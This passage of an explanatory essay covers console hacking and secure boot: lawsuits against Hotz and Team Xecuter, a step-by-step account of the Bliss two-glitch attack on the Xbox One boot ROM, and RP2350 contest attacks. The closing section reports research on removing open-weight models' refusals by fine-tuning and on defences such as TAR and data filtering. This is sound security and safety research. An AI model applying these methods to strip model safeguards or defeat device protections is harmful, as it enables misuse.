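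The suit may have discouraged some people from publishing, though this is hard to measure. JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz*, a case summary from Harvard Law School, notes that the hacker collective Anonymous attacked Sony's servers in response to the suit. It also reports an objection by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the settlement stops Hotz from sharing even information he had obtained legally.

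### Team Xecuter and other sellers

Criminal law was more effective against a business. Team Xecuter had over a dozen members, including developers, manufacturers, web designers and resellers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington (*Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*), the group built online libraries of pirated games for its customers and delivered several of its devices with pirated games installed.

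Gary Bowser, a Canadian, ran the websites and answered customers' questions. The authorities arrested him abroad in September 2020, and he pleaded guilty in October 2021 to trafficking in circumvention devices and to a related conspiracy. According to TorrentFreak (2022), prosecutors asked for five years in prison, partly as a warning to others, while the defence asked for 19 months. The judge sentenced him to 40 months in February 2022.

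Bowser also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution. Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes* reports that he agreed to pay another $10 million to settle a civil suit. He said he was paid $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot's *Nintendo says thank you after hacker Gary Bowser is given 40-month sentence*. At that rate he would need more than 1,200 years to earn $14.5 million, so the sums make more sense as a deterrent than as money Nintendo could expect to receive.

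Bowser's defence argued that others had run the operation and made the large profits. Two other men named in the indictment, Max Louarn of France and Yuanning Chen of China, were not in US custody when the court sentenced Bowser. Bowser, whose work as the group's spokesman had required him to be easy to find, thus received the longest publicly known punishment in the case.

Sellers are vulnerable to lawsuits because they have to advertise, take payment and deliver something, but some keep selling or ignore the courts. Patent Arcade's *Case Analysis* describes a PlayStation modchip dealer named Filipiak who signed an agreement with Sony in June 2004 to stop selling the chips, took them off his website and kept selling them by email. 3DTested reports that Nintendo sought $4.5 million from James Williams, a former moderator of a Reddit forum for Switch pirates, who was accused of distributing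 pirated games and never appeared in the case.

Bans and lawsuits don't stop the exploits from working. Anyone with a vulnerable Switch can still use the published code for its boot ROM bug without buying a hacking device. Lawsuits against sellers mostly affect people who can't or don't want to do the work themselves, probably most potential pirates.

### Linux, homebrew or piracy

fail0verflow argued in 2010 that hackers attack consoles mainly to run Linux and their own programs, and that piracy follows as a side effect. Its slides list 13 devices with the time each took to fall. These are some of them:

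| Device | Time until hacked | What hackers wanted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | Not given | Piracy | None listed |
| Xbox | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| PSP | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| Wii | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| PlayStation 3 | 4 years | Homebrew, piracy | Piracy |

The group believed the PS3 lasted so much longer because it had been open. Sony originally let owners install Linux through a feature called OtherOS, but left the feature out of the PS3 Slim in 2009. Early in 2010, Hotz used Linux on an older PS3 and a glitching attack on its memory to expose the hypervisor. Sony then removed OtherOS from the older models too, citing "security concerns", according to Computerwoche. The slides list 12 months between the PS3's closing and its hacking, apparently counted from the Slim's release.

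Nobody published a break of the PS3's flawed loaders or signatures for four years. That delay supports this argument, because a lack of interest explains it better than good design does.

But the timing does not fit the slides' account neatly. Hotz attacked the hypervisor while OtherOS was still available on older consoles, and he got in through OtherOS. OtherOS also never gave owners everything they wanted, since it kept Linux from using the console's 3D graphics. And because the PS3 is the only open console on the list, it is hard to separate the effect of its openness from that of its other differences.

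The modchip trade is a stronger objection. Filipiak was selling chips for PlayStations years before Sony closed the PS3 to Linux, and PSJailbreak was a commercial product that, by fail0verflow's own account, led to piracy. Team Xecuter announced a hack of the Switch in December 2017, months before any homebrew group released the boot ROM exploit. Someone would have broken the Switch for money even if nobody had wanted to run Linux on it.

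The disagreement is smaller if we distinguish the people who find flaws from the people who use them. Many finders seem to want to run Linux or to enjoy the challenge, so a vendor that permits homebrew may lose some of its most capable opponents. Most people who later install the hacks have simpler aims. Nine of the 13 entries on fail0verflow's list give piracy as the effect, whatever the hackers intended.

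In PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), Sony's lawyer Riley Russell said the company had sued to protect its intellectual property and its customers, and Hotz said he had never meant to make piracy easier. Both may have been sincere, but once a signing key is published, pirates can use it too. Prosecutors in the Bowser case stressed the harm to small studios, which have less income to lose than Nintendo. Many players who commented on the Hotz settlement cared more about cheating and wanted modified consoles kept off the network.

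The case for access is that exploits can keep devices usable after their makers stop supporting them. fail0verflow noted that the Switch exploit can revive any Tegra device that won't start, unless the hardware is damaged or someone has burned the wrong fuses. Lu's SHIELD TV was one such device, and Katze had a similar aim with the Magic Leap headset.

Games that depend on servers have the same problem. Pretendo, a volunteer project, runs replacements for the online services that Nintendo closed on the 3DS and Wii U. According to a post in the project's forum thread *When will Switch servers come out for Pretendo?*, it bans misbehaving consoles by their factory certificates, as Nintendo did, because cheaters could otherwise keep coming back. A replacement service for the Switch, according to the same post, would first have to get around Nintendo's certificate check. Owners of Switches from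 before mid-2018 can use the boot ROM bug to install software that does this without Nintendo's approval.

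## Can a root of trust be designed to last?

A well-designed root of trust can last for as long as a product is on sale, though probably not forever. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse conference. Bliss briefly cuts the chip's voltage at two points during startup, each time making the processor carry out instructions incorrectly, so it doesn't rely on a programming mistake. No update can protect the consoles it works on.

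### A console built to resist its owner

Tony Chen, one of the architects of the Xbox One's security, described the design publicly in 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) noted that hackers had modified every earlier console to allow piracy, whatever its maker did to prevent it.

A console maker has to assume that the attacker owns the machine and has it on a workbench, whereas PC security usually protects the owner from strangers. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's report on Chen's talk, explains that makers sell consoles at a loss and recover the money on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business. Microsoft wanted a hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. That let the designers set aside attacks that need expensive laboratory equipment for every console.

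The designers trusted only the main chip, whose parts are too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. An owner can tap any wire on the circuit board or replace any other component with an imitation, so data from the flash storage, the hard drive, the disc drive and even the working memory may be false. The chip therefore decrypts a game and encrypts it again with a different key before putting it in working memory.

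Each key is available only at the boot stage that needs it. The boot ROM, for example, can decrypt the first boot loader with a key common to all consoles, but no later code can reach that key. According to *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of Gaasedelen's talk, Microsoft signed and protected each higher layer separately and tied it to keys that change over time. Someone who breaks one version can't use it to decrypt or run the next. Fuses also keep owners from going back to old versions. On the PS3, the ability to do so had undermined many of Sony's fixes.

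Microsoft could replace everything except the boot ROM, which runs on a small security processor inside the main chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts its size at about 64 kilobytes, of which some 19 are program code. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, the program runs once, in a straight line. An attack like checkm8, in which the boot ROM has to leave recovery mode and enter it again, would have little to work with. The boot ROM also has several protections against glitches and snooping:

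- Error-correcting bits in the silicon reveal an instruction that has changed on its way to the processor.
- Thirteen checkpoints keep a running hash of the program's progress and halt the console if a step is missing or out of order.
- The program pauses 37 times for a random period. The pauses make up almost half of the roughly 300,000 instructions it runs.
- A memory protection unit divides memory into 12 regions, so the code that reads the flash storage can reach only the memory it needs.
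- Fuses turn off the status codes that would reveal how far startup has got, and the chip has no usable debugging connection.

### Finding the right moment

A voltage glitch connects the chip's supply line to ground for a fraction of a microsecond. The processor then lacks the power to finish an operation correctly but doesn't shut down. The hard part is hitting the right instruction. On the Xbox 360, hackers could follow the status codes, slow down the processor's clock and send a pulse to the reset pin. Microsoft removed all three options from the Xbox One.

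Gaasedelen started in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before. He measured the current flowing into the chip, which varies with what the processor is doing, and found the random pauses in the traces. Because of these pauses, a glitch at a fixed time after power-on would hit a different instruction at every start. He needed events that he could detect from outside the chip and that came shortly before the instruction he wanted to disturb.

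One such event comes early, when the boot ROM configures the chip's output pins and their voltage changes slightly. Right afterward, the boot ROM checks the fuses that turn off the status codes. Gaasedelen had the console restart automatically hundreds of times, with a glitch at this point, until the processor ignored the fuses and began to send the codes, which gave him a map of the startup process. It would have been safer for Microsoft to leave the code for these messages out of the boot ROM than to disable it with fuses, because a single fault could re-enable it.

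Bliss itself needed more precise timing than the power supply's ready signal provided, since that signal varied by up to a millisecond. The chip reads three fuse lines before it starts, which causes voltage dips of about 50 millivolts. Gaasedelen amplified these dips to get a timing mark that varied by only 175 nanoseconds, more than 5,000 times less.

### Two faults in one start

Bliss works like this:

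1. The boot ROM runs a loop that sets up the 12 memory regions. The first glitch makes the processor leave the loop early and skip the instruction that turns on memory protection.
2. The boot ROM copies the header of the next boot loader from flash storage, where the attacker has put their own data. It has to read the header before it can check the signature.
3. The copy routine carries the data in the processor's registers. When it finishes, it should restore their earlier contents. The second glitch disrupts this, so the attacker's data stays in the registers and the processor jumps to an address taken from it.
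4. The address leads to the header itself. Because memory protection is off, the processor runs the header as a program. The program alters the saved registers of the processor's privileged mode and so gains full control.

Gaasedelen had already made the copy fault work without a second fault, but memory protection then confined him to a small part of the chip's memory. The 13 checkpoints evidently didn't detect that the protection hadn't been set up. If the boot ROM had checked that protection was on before accessing the flash storage, an attacker would probably have needed a third fault.

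The attacker gains control before the boot ROM has derived the later keys or checked any signature. Discarding keys after each stage does not stop the attack, because none has been discarded yet. Gaasedelen read out the fuses and decrypted the boot loaders, and an attacker can run altered versions of all the software above them, including the hypervisor.

Semiconductor Engineering gives each glitch a success rate of about 1%, so the chance that both succeed in one start is

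0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Finding the right settings took millions of restarts, partly because skipping the protection loop changed the timing of the copy. The CyberSec Guru reports that the search wore out several storage chips and that the finished attack succeeds within 1 to 30 minutes. Fitting 10,000 attempts into 30 minutes would require five to six restarts a second, so either the console restarts that fast or the refined settings work more than 1% of the time.

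### Repeating the attack at home

Using Bliss requires soldering three or four wires to the circuit board, removing a few capacitors from its underside, and adding a transistor and a cheap microcontroller. If left in place, the capacitors would keep the voltage from dropping because they store charge.

Even the exploratory glitch that turns on the status codes was hard to reproduce, as Torus describes in *Achieving Bliss Part 1*. Torus relied on leaked circuit diagrams to find where to solder. The first setup lowered the voltage only from 1.2 to 1.0 volts, which didn't disturb the processor, while a later one restarted the whole console. A mislabelled capacitor delayed the work by another week or two, and the best timing seemed to change with the temperature.

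A seller could do most of this work for buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* suggests that someone could now build a modchip that times the glitches automatically. Bliss has to succeed at every start, but a modchip could stay inside the console and repeat the glitches until they work. Owners may tolerate the wait. PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details* says that for almost six years, the only way to modify an Xbox 360 was a glitch that could take several minutes per start.

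Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. In the One S, One X and Series consoles, Microsoft gave the reset functions and the security functions separate processors and added monitors that detect voltage drops. *Hardening with Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation (Weston, 2018), lists glitch protection among the One X's features. Microsoft had switched on such monitors by the end of 2014, so original-model consoles made after that may resist Bliss too. Gaasedelen suspects the logic that evaluates the monitors could itself be vulnerable to a glitch, but he has no plans to attempt one.

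### What twelve years of resistance are worth

The Switch's boot ROM held for about a year, and the PS3 held for four. The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted until newer consoles had largely replaced the console, as TechSpot points out. By then, piracy could no longer do Microsoft much harm.

But the boot ROM was easier to break than the 12 years suggest. Gaasedelen needed about two years, starting without experience of this kind of attack. Other capable people may have had little reason to try. According to Tom's Hardware, most of the console's games are also available on the PC in better quality. Commenters on Hacker News say that Microsoft offered an official developer mode that let owners install their own programs and emulators of older consoles. Their evidence is anecdotal, but it fits fail0verflow's argument that the PS3 survived for so long because it ran Linux.

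By Microsoft's own $600 standard, the result is mixed. The parts for Bliss cost far less than that, but the labour and the risk of ruining the board still protect the remaining consoles. A reliable modchip would remove much of that protection. Even so, the design met its makers' needs during the years when the console earned most of its money.

### Why correct code can still fail

Programmers assume that the processor executes each instruction correctly. Fault injection breaks this assumption, so the processor can end up in a state that the program could never produce if it ran correctly.

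*Glitching a $20k Piece of History* (Lu, 2019) describes a Sony boot program that used one area of memory both as a buffer for outside data and as the place from which the processor runs its exception handlers, the code that responds to certain errors. This was normally safe because nothing in the program could cause such an error. For instance, its only two divisions were by a nonzero constant. But a glitch can turn a harmless instruction into an invalid one, and the processor then runs whatever the attacker has put where the matching handler should be.

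The same problem limits formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a given property for every possible input. Boot ROMs suit this method because they are small and never change. To rule out the Switch's bug, the engineers would have had to prove that no USB query copies more bytes than the buffer can hold. The attempt would have failed at the endpoint status query and exposed the mistake.

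However, a proof covers only what its model includes. Verifying Apple's USB code would have missed usbliter8 unless the model also included the controller's faulty subtraction. A proof that assumes a working processor also can't rule out Bliss. Formal verification could still remove the bugs that attackers can exploit with only a cable, and those bugs have done the most damage on consoles and phones. Attackers would then have to open the device.

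### Repeated checks, random delays and detectors

Designers can make a glitch harder to exploit by repeating important checks, so that one fault isn't enough. If each fault succeeds with probability *p* and the faults are independent, an attacker who needs *n* of them in one start has to make about 1/*p*ⁿ attempts. At a success rate of 1% and six attempts per second, the average times would be:

| Faults needed | Attempts | Time |
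|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17 seconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 28 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 46 hours |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 193 days |

Requiring two faults is therefore a weak defense against a machine that can keep restarting the device, but requiring four would be a strong one. In practice, attackers look for a single fault that bypasses several checks.

The best public evidence on such defences comes from the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024 and uses on its Pico 2 board. It has four glitch detectors and a coprocessor that repeats checks, confirms that steps happen in the right order and can add random delays. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that succeeded despite these defences.

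In one of them, Marius Muench sent the chip an ordinary restart command over USB. The code that receives this command checks it with extra protection against faults, but then passes it to a shared routine that treats it as safe. Muench made the processor skip one instruction in that routine. The chip then behaved as if it had received a command from trusted software to start a program at a chosen address, which it does without checking a signature.

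Random delays make an attacker who times glitches blindly miss the right instruction most of the time. On the RP2350 a delay can last from 0 to 127 clock cycles, which should reduce the success rate of such a glitch by a factor of up to 128. But the security company Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found that an attacker can measure these delays from outside. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) now advises against using them because they can make attacks easier. The Xbox One's pauses similarly failed because Gaasedelen timed his glitches from events he could observe.

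Glitch detectors reset the chip when they sense an abnormal voltage. At their highest sensitivity, the RP2350's detectors caught many glitches but missed enough to keep attacks practical. According to Muench and colleagues, the detectors were calibrated for a 150 MHz clock, while the USB boot loader runs on a slower one. Hextree avoided the detectors with electromagnetic pulses, which disturb a small area of the chip and can leave the detectors unaffected.

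### What a public prize found

Raspberry Pi put a secret into the RP2350's fuse memory and offered $10,000 to the first person who could read it. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winners, who each received the full $20,000. Hextree found a fifth attack outside the contest.

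| Attack | Effect | Remedy for chips already sold | Corrected chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to the fuse memory (Aedan Cullen) | Debugging and disabled processor cores came back on | None | Fixed |
| Voltage glitch (Marius Muench) | The chip started an unsigned program | A fuse that disables this kind of restart | Fixed |
| Laser pulse (Kévin Courdesses) | The chip checked a signed program but ran an unsigned one | None | Fixed |
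| Two electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | The secret stayed readable over USB | Fuses that turn off the USB boot loader, and USB updates with it | Fixed |
| Ion beam (IOActive) | Researchers could read stored bits in pairs | Storing secrets in a form that hides them | Not fixed |

Cullen's attack exploited a check meant to detect power failures. The chip reads a known value from the fuse memory shortly before or after it reads its security settings. If the value is wrong, the settings can't be trusted either. But without power, the memory may repeat the last value read from it. Cullen cut the power right after a correct check, so the chip used the known value as its security settings, which happened to turn debugging on.

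The contest exposed weaknesses that private testing had missed. According to the security company IOActive, two independent firms had tested the chip's secure boot and glitch detector for months before its release. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated its detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost of a laser attack. Courdesses had built his own laser equipment on a limited budget.

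A corrected chip was available by the end of July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the company changed only some of the wiring layers on top of the silicon, which was enough to replace the boot ROM. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold over half a million Pico 2 boards, and other companies had put the chip in their products. Offering a prize before mass production would have been more useful, though few vendors want strangers to examine a chip they haven't launched.

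A reader asked whether the contest just publicised exploits. Eben Upton, who runs Raspberry Pi, agreed that it did and that the best policy may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. He objected to vendors that pretend everything is fine when attackers already know about a flaw. A prize therefore makes most sense early, while the maker can still fix flaws in most of the chips it will ever sell.

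In July 2025, Raspberry Pi opened a second contest, for attacks that recover an encryption key by measuring the RP2350 chip's power use. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company then turned off some of the defences and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. The lack of winners is only weak evidence of security, since the first contest also had none at first, and one reader thought the prize was too small to attract the right people.

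### A small ROM, published code and few shared secrets

Two of the five attacks on the RP2350 used its USB boot mode, which adds code and extra paths to the startup process. OpenTitan's ROM is deliberately small and leaves more work to an updatable second stage. This stage, described in OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT*, locks access to critical parts of the chip and verifies the device owner's software.

A lasting boot ROM also has to stay secure as mathematics and computing advance. Even if the ROM has no bugs, a large quantum computer could work out the vendor's RSA signing key. OpenTitan therefore supports a second type of signature, ML-DSA, which should withstand such a computer. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for building into larger chips, takes a similar approach. The CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for Caliptra provides for four elliptic-curve keys and 32 keys for LMS, a type of signature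 based only on hashes. The fuses hold a hash of all these keys. Makers have to include such alternatives from the start because nobody can add a signature scheme to the ROM later.

Publishing the specification and code lets outsiders compare what the ROM does with what it should do, before and after manufacture, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look closely. The 64 bugs that MacDonald and colleagues found with AI agents were in code that was already public. Still, secrecy didn't protect the Switch or the Xbox One permanently, and it kept friendly reviewers away.

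Giving each device different keys limits what an attacker gains from an expensive attack. Keysight estimates that an ion-beam machine with an operator costs $400 to $600 an hour, and that reading one RP2350 takes several days. Three eight-hour days would cost $9,600 to $14,400. If every device contains the same secret, 10,000 users could split that cost for about a dollar each. If the secrets differ, the attacker has to pay the full amount for each device, which is far more than Microsoft's $600 threshold. A console maker can't avoid shared secrets entirely, since every console has to read the same discs.

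Designers who use the RP2350 can also make IOActive's reading method less useful by storing each bit next to its opposite. The method showed only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits was 1, so the two possible pairs, 01 and 10, would look the same.

### AI and code that nobody can patch

In April 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, an article from the chip-industry supplier Arteris, reports that the model quickly found a bug that more than 25 years of human review and millions of automated tests had missed. Schneier's May newsletter (2026) reported that Mythos had found 271 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at finding flaws.

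No public report appears to credit AI with discovering a boot ROM flaw in a console or phone in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine attributes usbliter8 to researchers at Paradigm Shift. But according to The CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen used AI extensively in his work on Bliss to write emulators of the boot ROM and the hardware around it, so that he could simulate attacks without wearing out more consoles. AI's help may partly explain how he succeeded within about two years as a newcomer to glitching.

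Before manufacture, a boot ROM's maker can have the best available AI models examine its code, perhaps 20 kilobytes, as often as it likes, probably for much less than the cost of a silicon revision. After manufacture, attackers will have better models every year the device stays in use. A vendor that relied on the obscurity of its machine code is even worse off, because AI can help outsiders understand the code once they have extracted it.

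Searching old boot ROMs for flaws can still help a vendor decide which owners to warn and what to correct in the next chip. It may also find flaws that an update can block, like the Switch's sleep bug. AI will probably speed up fault injection less than the search for ordinary bugs, because someone still has to solder wires to a real chip and restart it thousands of times.

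## How do protections built into released AI models compare with a boot ROM?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Developers build protections into these models to prevent misuse, such as getting help with a biological weapon. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot repair their copies, just as Nintendo could not repair the boot ROM in a Switch it had sold. But anyone who has the model can change its protections, because they are part of the weights, whereas nobody can rewrite a boot ROM.

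In a 2026 test of 21 open models, researchers broke down the refusals of every one. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better because an attacker then has to teach it to the model, but this only makes misuse harder and doesn't prevent it.

### Protections inside the weights

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The developer sets them by training, in which a program repeatedly shows the model a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. Each adjustment is called a step. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first phase on a huge collection of text. Anyone with the weights can later continue training the model on text they choose. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less computing power than pretraining.

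The most common protection is to train the model, after pretraining, to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them usually stays in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning. Many begin with unlearning, further training that suppresses knowledge of a chosen subject. The developer then trains the model so that later attempts to restore that knowledge make little progress.

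With data filtering, the developer removes texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model doesn't learn the subject and the developer doesn't need to train in a refusal that someone could later remove.

A watermark can help people trace a text or image to the model that produced it, though it doesn't prevent misuse. For instance, a text generator might favour certain words in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this kind of watermark depends on the program that runs the model, so users can switch it off. Developers can also train a mark into the weights, such as an unusual response to a particular input. This kind of mark is harder to remove, but it is difficult to make it both robust and inconspicuous.

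Companies that run a model on their own servers add filters outside the model that check requests and answers. They can publish these filters along with an open model, but a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

### Point by point

| | Boot ROM | Safeguard in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the maker repair copies already released? | No | No |
| Can the holder rewrite it? | No | Yes, by further training |
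| What does an attacker need? | A bug, a leaked key or a well-timed fault | Computing time and suitable training data |
| Does anything check the altered software? | Yes, unless the attacker gets around the check | No |
| How long does a break last? | Often only until the next restart | Permanently, in the altered copy |
| What does the next user need? | Usually a cable or a soldering iron | A file |

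The most important difference is that a console's boot ROM rejects unsigned software, while the programs that run AI models load any weights in the right format. A developer could sign the original weights so that users could confirm their download was genuine, but the signature wouldn't stop anyone from running an altered version. A model's trained refusals are therefore closer to boot code in flash memory, which an attacker can replace.

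Attackers can also remove a model's refusals even if the developer trained them perfectly, because the kind of training that created them can undo them. The Switch exploit, by contrast, depended on a mistake, and wouldn't have worked if NVIDIA had limited one length in its USB code. Reviewing code more carefully before release would have helped NVIDIA and Apple, but it doesn't stop attackers from retraining a model.

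Data filtered out of a model's training set is more like a vendor's signing key, because nobody can extract either from the product if neither is in it. But outsiders can't work out a signing key if the vendor uses it correctly, whereas much of the biology data that developers filter out is available in libraries and on the internet. An attacker can collect that data and train the model on it, so how well filtering works depends on how much time and money this takes.

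### Training a model to resist training

In August 2024 a group of researchers tried to make unlearning permanent. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks on the model before its release:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which scrambles the model's internal response to text on the forbidden subject.
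2. A program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps.
3. The program works out how to change the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would have left the model more uncertain about the forbidden text.
4. It makes that change, together with a correction that keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

The program repeats the last three steps 750 times with different simulated attacks.

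The researchers applied TAR to Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They measured its knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions are related to dangerous subjects without being dangerous themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. They then fine-tuned the model in 26 different ways, by default for 500 steps each. These are the biology results, compared with RMU, an earlier unlearning method:

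| | WMDP biology score before the attacks | Average after the attacks | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Nearly all the knowledge came back with RMU. With TAR, most of it seemed to stay removed, although the model's general knowledge score fell by over 12 points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

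Four months later, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on a TAR model that its makers had published. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training texts. The original results fell within the range they observed, but the best run of every attack raised the biology score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. An average is a poor measure of a safeguard if an attacker can try again and keep the best result. The Xbox One attack also fails on most attempts, but it has to succeed again every time the console starts, while a successful fine-tuning run never needs repeating.

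Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because TAR severely disrupted the first few steps of training, and that small changes to the training settings avoided this. The safeguard seems to have blocked one way of retrieving the knowledge more than it removed the knowledge. An earlier version of the TAR model scored no better than chance on the standard test but above 45% when the same questions were put in a chat format.

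TAR also had large side effects. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Qi and colleagues recommend stating exactly what such safeguards withstand, rather than dismissing them as useless. Makers of burglar-resistant safes already do this. A safe rated TL-15 has to hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. Microsoft similarly set out to make hacking the Xbox One cost more than $600.

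### The test of 21 models

Those experiments are two years old, but the results from 2026 are no better for trained safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and picked the most harmful result. The comparison counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a general test, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason isn't much of a threat.

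They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. None had more than about 8 billion weights, but larger models don't seem to resist attacks better. In a smaller experiment with one type of attack, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

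The researchers themselves also applied seven published defences to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and made no difference to the other two.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack. One called Booster, with its settings tuned for the purpose, reduced the harmfulness of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to give harmful answers, so a safeguard that a determined attacker can remove may still protect a company that only wants to adapt a model to its own documents.

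Defences consistently perform worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' reports. Casper and colleagues noted in August 2026 that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, still calls tamper resistance one of the central unsolved problems. It lists eight kinds of change a user might make to a model and says that available safeguards typically fail across this range.

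### Models that never learned

The best results so far come from data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the data for one model and removed texts related to biological threats before training the others.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining texts. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

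The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

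An attack of 10,000 steps uses 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used to train the models. The longest attacks took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Minutes seems too low for the longest attacks, but 34 processor-hours would still cost only about $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more.

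They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP test and its accompanying texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain, so they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the data has to be.

### An open book

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

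How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds little if a search engine can find the dangerous document, because the person using the model could find it too. However, that person may not know what to search for or how to combine the results, and an expert's help is most valuable for these tasks. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained in the subject would search better than one that knows nothing about it, as human experts do, but they know of no test of this in large models.

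Filtering also can't remove every kind of harmful behaviour, though it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge that filtering could remove. Computer security is difficult to filter because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

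Newer work mostly supports filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a document with a few unwanted passages may otherwise be useful. They worked with models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger of these models. If that trend continues, filtering could work better on the large models that cause the most concern.

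Developers of biological models already rely on this method. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. According to the study of protein models, other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody can tell how much of the lost ability they recovered, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

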